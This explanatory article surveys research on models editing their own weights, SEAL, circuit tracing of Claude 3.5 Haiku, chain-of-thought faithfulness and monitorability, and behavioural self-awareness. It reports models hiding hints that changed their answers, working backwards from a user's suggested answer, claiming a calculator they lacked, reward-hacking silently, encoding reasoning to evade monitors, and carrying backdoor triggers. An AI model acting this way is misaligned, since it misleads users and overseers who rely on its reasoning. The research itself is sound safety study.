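The experiments give Lambert's side some support. On the island, written notes preserved techniques from one hour to the next, and stored attempts helped Qwen3.5-9B more than weight updates did. But both tests took place in small, stable environments. A model that had spent years in a job would have more useful experience than fits in a prompt, so software would have to select from it or summarise it. Weight updates might then matter more. In the database setting, which had twice as many tasks as the others, weight updates did slightly better than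 stored records, though one setting doesn't establish a trend.

Weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, and some researchers would prefer a different kind of model. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed one that would switch between learning by observation and learning by acting.

Douglas's forecast does not seem to have come true in the main consumer products. In their documentation from the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic describe memory as stored information that users can edit or delete, and neither describes a model whose weights adapt to an individual user. The companies may have made more progress in unreleased systems. If stored notes count as a solution, the forecast is arguably partly right, since ChatGPT's memory improved a good deal over the year. But it is hard to call that memory satisfying when it still misses more than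 a quarter of the preferences in OpenAI's own tests.

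## A model that edits its own weights

Engineers at Cursor designed the training that turns users' responses into new weights. Some researchers have let the model do part of this work. In SEAL, an MIT system from 2025, a model writes its own training data, and ordinary gradient steps then change its weights. In a newer experiment, a model uses a Python program to read its weights and replace some of them with values it has worked out itself.

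The newer experiment is described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint by Fan, He and colleagues. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and reports no independent replication as of 26 November.

### What the model receives

The main model is Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights. Before a session starts, the software runs it on 256 practice maths problems and gives it the graded answers. At each turn, the model can write a program that reads or changes its weights, or have the software run it. In a run, the model either answers a batch of practice problems or gets back its hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream after chosen layers. A session allows 20 runs and 200 programs. The software rejects any program that computes gradients and blocks changes to the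 embeddings, the final normalisation and the output matrix.

The edits affect only the runs the model requests. The model doing the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout the session, so even here it edits a copy of itself.

The instructions also suggested that the model first look at its wrong and unfinished answers, then find the components responsible and test changes at several strengths. One of the supplied functions weakens a chosen direction in a weight matrix, but the model still had to choose the layer, the direction and the strength.

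### One session, step by step

In the session that Fan and colleagues follow most closely, answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. The model hit that limit on 80.5 per cent of the practice problems, but 96 per cent of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.

The model then compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, so it first edited layers 56 and 48 of 64. Those edits mostly made it worse. After eight runs without success, it moved to layer 8 in case the problem started in an earlier layer.

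There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $u$. It changed the two matrices through which the layer adds to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP:

$$W\leftarrow W-\alpha\,uu^{\top}W,\qquad \alpha=0.05$$

For any input $z$, the product $u^{\top}Wz$ is the part of the output that points along $u$, and the formula subtracts 5 per cent of it. If a matrix used to add 10 units along $u$ and 4 units in another direction, it now adds 9.5 and 4.

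To check an edit, the model can request a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $j$ to problem $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. With $n$ answers to each of $m$ problems, the test reports the average change and its standard error:

$$d_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g_{ij}^{\text{edited}}-g_{ij}^{\text{base}}\big),\qquad \hat\delta=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\hat\delta)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

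Averaging by problem matters because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The seeds do not make the runs exactly repeatable, so a few answers would change even without an edit.

The model tested the layer 8 edit three times, on 20, 30 and 39 problems, and accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points. Each test included all the problems from the one before, so the results were not independent. The model had then used up its runs, and it submitted the edit.

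Fan and colleagues then tested the edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The gain was narrowly significant on the test they had chosen in advance (p = 0.038), but it was far smaller than the 7.3 points the model had measured on its practice problems.

### Eight more sessions

In a second protocol, the model could compare up to four edits in one run. Before it decided whether to submit an edit, the software also tested the edit on 256 reserved practice problems. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions. The model withdrew in five of them, three times because none of its edits had worked and twice after the check showed almost no gain. It submitted an edit in the other three:

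| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Accuracy on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Five times the part along one direction subtracted in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be chance, but the gain in session 1 could easily be. The check gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, so the model could not have used it to tell which edit was better.

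Session 8's edit, the most successful, raises the time-step bias rather than targeting a direction. Three quarters of the model's layers use a form of DeltaNet, and this bias helps control how quickly old content fades from their memory. According to the model's own explanation, raising the bias makes the content fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit applies a single adjustment everywhere, and a simple automated search over such settings might also have found it. The reported tests cover only maths, so they don't show whether the edit makes the model worse at recalling the start of a long document.

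Fan and colleagues' eight sessions don't show that improvements accumulate, because every session started from the original weights and the sessions differed only in their random seed. The paper says that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the sessions. Each submitted edit replaced the last one, and the three scores rose from 57.8 to 63.8 per cent. If the edits had arrived in the opposite order, the same procedure would have shown accuracy falling. Three different scores will be in rising order one time in six by chance. To test whether improvements accumulate, session 9 would have to start from the weights that session 8 produced.

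### More finished answers

An answer counts as wrong if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit. The original model ran out of tokens in 33.6 per cent of its answers to the new problems, and the model from session 8 did so in 26.1 per cent. Dividing each accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives

$$\frac{57.2}{66.4}=86.1\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{63.8}{73.9}=86.3\%$$

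The edited model was therefore hardly more accurate on the answers it finished. If the additional finished answers were correct at the original rate, they account for about 6.5 of the 6.6 points. The same calculation for session 2 again gives 86.1 per cent.

Finishing sooner is an improvement, since users pay for every token and an unfinished answer is useless, but it is different from becoming better at maths. Only about a sixth of the unedited model's unfinished answers had fallen into repetition, so many of the others might have finished with a higher token limit. A fair comparison would also give the unedited model more tokens or tell it to be brief.

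### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model and asked the original to repair it. They overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the normal values. The copy then solved none of its practice problems. They told the original only that some values had been corrupted.

The model first tried several edits to the earliest layers, but they failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162.3 in any other matrix. The model wrote a rule that capped every weight at 15 times the median and applied it to the layer 30 matrix and to 19 others in layers 0 to 10.

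Accuracy on 200 new problems rose from 0 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping only the matrix in layer 30 would have raised it to 55.0 per cent. The model had found the fault but misdiagnosed the damage as widespread, and its unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, average accuracy on six sets of image problems also rose, from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent before the damage.

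The capped values have almost no relation to the original ones. The repair makes the noise small enough for the rest of the network to work despite it, but it does not recover what the eight rows contained. The damage was also easy to find with a simple statistic because it was so large. The researchers had to use a fault this extreme because noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread had left the model about as accurate as before.

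The intact model did the repair, working on a copy of its weights that differed in only eight rows. Fan and colleagues compare this to a robot that fixes itself, but the damaged copy, whose answers were mostly broken text, never had to reason about its own fault. The intact model did not have the original values to copy from. The software did not block access to other files, but the researchers checked all 573 programs from the first protocol and the repair sessions, and none had opened a file of undamaged weights.

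It isn't clear that the editor and the edited model needed to be the same. Two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra could edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller model that often got stuck repeating itself. According to the Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent. The method did not significantly improve the maths performance of a Gemma model that rarely got stuck.

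Qwen3.5 27B likewise learned about itself from graded answers, files of hidden states and test results, all of which another model could have read, so its diagnosis is not evidence of privileged access. Having another model of similar ability edit the same weights with the same tools would show whether a model has an advantage when the weights are its own. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably has this ability only because it trained on accounts of people doing similar experiments. The same could be true of Qwen, since researchers had already published methods for removing a direction from a model's weights.

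### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave both tasks to three smaller models from the same family:

| Model | Editing its own weights | Accuracy of the damaged copy after the attempt | Accuracy of the undamaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | 0% | 9.0% |
| 4B | Withdrew its edits | 0% | 41.0% |
| 9B | Submitted an edit that lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 27B | Withdrew in its first session; gained 1.1 points in its second | 33.0% | 58.5% |

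When the 2B model tried to edit itself, nine in ten of its programs failed. It wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could change. This was false because the weights were available in its Python session. The 4B model tried guesses such as adding random noise, and its edited version solved nothing in any of 17 paired tests. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show any loss of accuracy.

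Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this best, because all four models had the same token limit and only the largest succeeded, although each had only one attempt. In the other task, the 27B model's successful session used a limit of 4,096 tokens, lower than the smaller models' limit, which made tests quicker and allowed more of them. In its one completed session at the smaller models' limit, the 27B model found that its hidden states repeated every 32 tokens while it was stuck in a loop. It weakened the direction associated with looping, which helped on ten chosen problems but not on a broader set of thirty, so it withdrew the edit. No model in the family improved itself at that limit, though the 27B model responded more sensibly to its test results than the smaller models did.

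### Writing training data instead of weights

In SEAL, the model writes training text, and gradient descent determines the new weight values. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls this text a self-edit. In the paper's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and lists its implications. The software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the list, then removes the passage from the context and asks the model questions about it.

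This resembles the added inferences that Lampinen and colleagues used for fine-tuning, but SEAL also trains the model to write more useful ones. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software trained a separate copy on each self-edit and scored the copy's answers. It kept the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tuned the model to write more like it. With $C$ as the passage and $\theta$ as the weights, the two loops are

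$$\theta'=\text{FineTune}(\theta,\text{SE}),\qquad \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{SE}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\text{score of }\theta'\text{ on questions about }C\big]$$

Scoring was slow, because every self-edit required a short training run. One round took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The resulting accuracy on new passages, without the text in the context, was:

| Fine-tuning data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
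|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With 200 passages, most of the improvement came simply from adding implications, and SEAL's training added another 2.8 points. With single passages, SEAL's training added 7.3 points, which made the training data from a fairly small model as effective as GPT-4.1's.

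Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where each self-edit specified training settings and ways to transform the examples. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The researchers used only eight puzzles, selected because a hand-designed configuration could solve them all.

Both SEAL and the Qwen experiment restrict what a model can change about its own learning. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any program that specifies how a system should modify itself. It notes that self-edits in SEAL can contain only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

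Unlike Fan and colleagues, Zweiger and colleagues tested successive changes. They gave the model a series of passages, updated its weights after each one, and asked again about all the earlier passages. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, but it did not collapse. SEAL's reward depended only on performance on the current passage, so nothing in the training discouraged catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing lost knowledge, but this would require testing the model on old material after every candidate update, which would make an already slow procedure slower.

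## Explaining how a sum was done

When Qwen3.5 27B looked for faults in its own weights, it had test results and files of hidden states to work from. A chatbot has no such data when a user asks how it reached an answer, but it usually gives an explanation anyway. To check that explanation, researchers need to know how the model computed the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation in some detail for one sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024.

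### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 in one forward pass, without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found two groups of activations working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, like an entry in a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

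Later layers combine the two results. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, the next closest number that ends in 5.

The researchers also put the sum to the model in a chat and told it to answer in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it had got that, and the model described the method that schools teach:

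| Part of the sum | What the researchers traced | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A stored rule for 6 and 9 gives a 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 |
| Size | At the same time, an estimate gives about 92 | Afterwards, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Result | The number near 92 that ends in 5 | 95 |

They also traced the chat version and found the same groups of activations, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

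### How far to trust the tracing

The individual numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has 30 million units called features, of which only about 235 are active at a typical token, and many of them respond to something a person can name. For a single prompt, the researchers can then split the input to any feature $t$ into contributions:

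$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The sum also includes the prompt's embeddings and an error term for what the substitute gets wrong. The researchers keep the contributions that most affect the output, then group similar features by hand.

To find out what each feature responds to, researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active on a regular grid of these sums, while a feature for "about 92" is active along a diagonal band. The model needs table-like features such as the first because no feature can go straight from the two numbers to "the sum is 5". A feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold, so one that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since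 those two sums contain the same four inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues then tested the paths by changing activations in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 39 + 59 is also 98. Better evidence against carrying is that the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact when they suppressed the last-digit path, because in the school method the tens digit depends on whether the last column adds up to 10 or more.

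The model also uses the same table entry outside arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The method still misses a good deal. On a smaller research model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, though the test left out the easiest cases. Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute's errors separately for each prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. They also copy the attention pattern from the original model, so the tracing can't show why attention moved one piece of information rather than another. The same change has fairly similar effects in the substitute and the original one layer later, but the effects match less closely over further layers.

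The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes. The untraced part of the computation could include a carrying step. But other groups have also found that language models add with several rough rules in parallel. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have published replications and extensions of the tracing method on Neuronpedia.

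### Why the explanation is not introspection

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Gradient steps shaped the two paths because those paths produce correct sums, while the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. Ordinary training doesn't compare an explanation with the activations that produced the answer, so it doesn't directly push the two to agree. Information about the computation is still available while the model writes its explanation, because the keys and values from the position where it computed 95 remain in the KV cache.

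Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four criteria that a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that a test must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the text the model received.

| Criterion | Requirement | The explanation of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
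| Accuracy | The description is correct | Fails, as far as the tracing shows |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | Probably fails, though nobody tested it directly |
| Internality | The state influences the description inside the model, not through text it has already written | Not met, because the sum and the answer in the chat are enough to write it |
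| Metacognitive representation | The model represents a fact about its own state before or while describing it | No sign of this |
| Privileged access | The report depends on information that the input doesn't supply | Fails, because anyone who learned addition at school could write it |

A report can be accurate without being grounded. A model that describes itself as a transformer may be repeating a fact from its training data, and it would then write the same sentence even if its design were different. Internality rules out reports that a model bases on its earlier replies, such as when it reads them and notices its own odd behaviour. If the researchers had forced the answer 98 and the explanation had changed to fit, the explanation would have looked grounded, but the model could have worked backwards from the "98" in the chat.

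Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to test. A model whose activations push it towards the word "love" may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without representing anything about its own thinking. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this point.

Some self-reports reflect the model's internal state better than its account of the sum does. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Features that promote such replies are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress those features. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport instead. The original reply was therefore grounded in an internal state. The mechanism can still go wrong, as when the model recognised the name of Andrej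 Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write.

An experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) shows how easy it is to overlook the question of privileged access. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences describing people's actions, with labels calculated from the model's own activations, and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, and it did as well or better. When they recalculated the labels so that they no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always choosing the most common label, so it had probably learned an ordinary text-classification task in the original experiment.

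Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection, because everything a model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody calls that introspection. They require the model to represent something about the state itself, for example that an answer was a guess. This requirement is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation and stricter than some philosophers' definitions, which let people learn about their own minds by inference, much as they learn about other people's. Humans would also fail some of these tests, because people often make up explanations for their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

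### Reasons written before an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its account of the sum after answering, so the account could not have affected the answer, whereas a scratchpad is written before the answer and can affect it. Researchers call a scratchpad faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the answer. They call it monitorable if a person or another model can detect the behaviour they are looking for by reading it, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

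Lindsey and colleagues traced three short scratchpads by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its computation, which took the square root of 64. When another required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found only a guess.

In the third case, the user gave the same cosine problem and claimed to have worked out the final answer, 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 in its activations and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed the working in its scratchpad to reach the new one. But on the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

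### Hints that change the answer

Tracing activations takes a lot of work, so most studies test faithfulness without looking inside the model. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to language models' prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues shifted the models' answers but were not mentioned in their written reasoning.

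Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a person's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata and information that someone had obtained unethically. They counted only the questions on which a hint changed the model's answer:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

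Young reports that scratchpads acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Scratchpads that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates slightly, but they then stopped rising. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints to earn reward, the model mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

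Newer models vary widely in how often they disclose a hint. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, several from late 2025 or early 2026, with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or 29 per cent of those given with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

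How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. They acknowledged 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9 per cent of suggestions from a person. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

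These percentages are inexact because they depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For suggestions from a person, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Rates of 25 per cent in one study and 90 per cent in another therefore show a difference between models only if both studies classified the text similarly.

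Young also searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of scratchpads but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. He concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. The figures don't establish suppression, because a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. But the figures do suggest that a reader who sees only the final answer will miss most of these cases.

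### What the companies report

Developers have begun to publish their own measurements, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, mostly on private data, so their results can't be ranked.

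Davies and Bearman argue that no single test is enough, because a scratchpad can mislead its readers in several ways:

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Working backwards from a user's answer | Add a hint and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Filler dots that improve a model's arithmetic | Change or remove the text and see whether accuracy falls as expected |
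| The wording carries a hidden code | Particular word choices that stand for intermediate results | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether accuracy falls |

Monitorability needs a separate test, which compares how often a monitor catches harmful behaviour with and without the scratchpad. If the monitor catches 60 per cent of cases from the model's actions alone and 90 per cent when it can also read the scratchpad, the scratchpad adds 30 percentage points. A scratchpad can help the monitor a lot and still leave out some of the influences on the answer.

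### When the model needs the scratchpad

The hint experiments test scratchpads on questions where they matter least. A model can copy a suggested answer in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need the text it writes. But if a problem takes more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has to write intermediate results in the text, where a monitor can read them. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this argument. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in an August 2025 post, cited in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

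Several experiments support the reply. The transformers studied by He and colleagues needed their written steps to track rearrangements, and the models in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system test acted on inserted reasoning even when it was wrong. In an earlier study of Claude models, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it. According to Young, the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. One would expect this variation if models rely on the text only for some tasks.

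The argument gets weaker as models improve. GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the nested arithmetic problems in Baherwani and colleagues' tests without writing anything, so a scratchpad on those problems would no longer have to contain the steps. Even on a hard problem, only the parts that need many steps have to appear in the text. Favouring the user's suggestion takes very little computation, so a model could do it throughout a long calculation without writing it down.

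### A record that was used and a full account of causes

In the cosine problem, the model wrote 0.8 and then multiplied by 5. A researcher could test whether it used the written number by replacing 0.8 with 0.6 and checking whether the answer changed from 4 to 3. If it did, the scratchpad would be a record of an intermediate result that the model used. It would still be a poor account of why the model answered 4, because the written reasoning does not include the user's suggestion, which produced the 0.8.

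Editing the text can show that a model used it, but can't rule out other influences on the answer. To find a cause the text omits, a researcher has to suspect it and vary it, as in the hint experiments, or trace the activations. Nobody can vary every feature of a prompt, so researchers can't list every cause for most real questions.

Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to stop a programming agent from deleting a database can act as soon as the agent writes down a plan to do so, whatever led to the plan. A bank that has to tell a customer why a model rejected their loan application needs the causes. If the model's written reasoning cites only a low income, but the customer's postcode also counted against them, the stated reason may be true and may have contributed to the decision, but it leaves out the factor the customer would want to challenge.

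## Describing what training put into the weights

A bank could ask its model how much a postcode counts against loan applicants, but it could not easily check the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to follow preferences they already knew. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on choices that followed randomly drawn preferences. They then asked the models to state those preferences, which no training text had described.

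### A hundred sets of random preferences

The training data covered 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on the same five attributes every time. For each character, the researchers drew five preference weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 (not to be confused with the model's own weights). The character then took the option $o$ with the higher score:

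$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that square metres and decibels are comparable. In an invented case with values from 0 to 1, Macbeth's choice might look like this:

| Attribute | Preference weight | Flat A: value, contribution | Flat B: value, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 20 | 0.9, 18 | 0.4, 8 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.8, −48 | 0.3, −18 |
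| Natural light | 10 | 0.7, 7 | 0.5, 5 |
| Quiet | 80 | 0.3, 24 | 0.6, 48 |
| Walkable neighbourhood | −30 | 0.6, −18 | 0.2, −6 |
| Score | | −17 | 37 |

Macbeth chooses flat B, although many people would prefer A, which is bigger, brighter and in a more walkable location. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the letter B. One choice reveals little about the preference weights, but each character made 50 choices.

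To check what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the preference weights behind their answers. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Asking for the preference weights

In separate conversations, the models saw further pairs of options. This time they had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving their choice. They therefore had no earlier choices in the context from which to work out the preferences. The table gives the correlation between the stated preference weights and those estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices:

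| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because the original models could have used it too. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two sets of numbers share, which is 29 per cent for 0.54 and 55 per cent for 0.74. The reports are therefore a fair guide to the overall pattern, but any one stated weight may be quite inaccurate. People are also imperfect at this, and the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in a study of humans is about 0.80.

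To train the models to report their preference weights, the researchers gave them the correct weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The models could not have memorised the answers, though they may have learned to use the scale better.

The last two rows, which cover 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences, are harder to interpret. For example, when Jean Valjean is choosing a cereal, a model's general knowledge might suggest that he wants a filling breakfast, and this could determine both the model's choice and the preference it reports. Another model with the same general knowledge might then describe the choices just as well, but the experiment didn't test such a model.

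### Risk, insecure code and a word game

The method came from Jan Betley and colleagues, who tested broader tendencies in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they fine-tuned models to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as such. Lindsey recounts that a model trained on the risky choices described its predisposition as "Risk-seeking". Other models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure.

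Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models, using LoRA adapters. In the third, the model learns to steer a conversation so that the user says a secret word that the model must not say.

| Trained tendency | Example question | Answers that described the tendency |
|---|---|---|
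| Taking risks | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write secure or insecure? | 82% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Define the word you want the user to say | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | The same | 68% |

The paper gives no scores for the original models, so it is hard to tell how much of this a model could get right by guessing. Some questions offer only two answers, and one question in the word game already contains the word "ring".

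A model can also fail to describe a behaviour it has learned well. Betley and colleagues trained some models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that these models could report having such a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). The model learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly, but did worse than the original model on questions about the backdoor.

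In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) later tested whether a model's self-descriptions change when training reverses a tendency. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They induced this effect in GPT-4.1 models, then reversed it with further training. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did.

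### One push towards a concept

Some of these results have a simple explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter in one layer of Gemma on risky or safe choices. The vectors it added to the model's activations lay along almost the same line at every token they checked, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, the model described its attitude to risk just as well. For a model trained on safe choices, the logit lens linked the vector to words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

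Gemma presumably had a concept of risk before the fine-tuning. If training pushes the activations towards that concept, the model becomes more likely both to choose risky options and to use the word "risk" when describing itself. That description is correct, but the model could produce it without examining its own tendency to take risks. The self-ratings of the misaligned models could arise in the same way. A useful control would be to ask the risk-taking model what other people prefer. If it again answers "risk" more often than the original model, the effect isn't specific to how the model describes itself.

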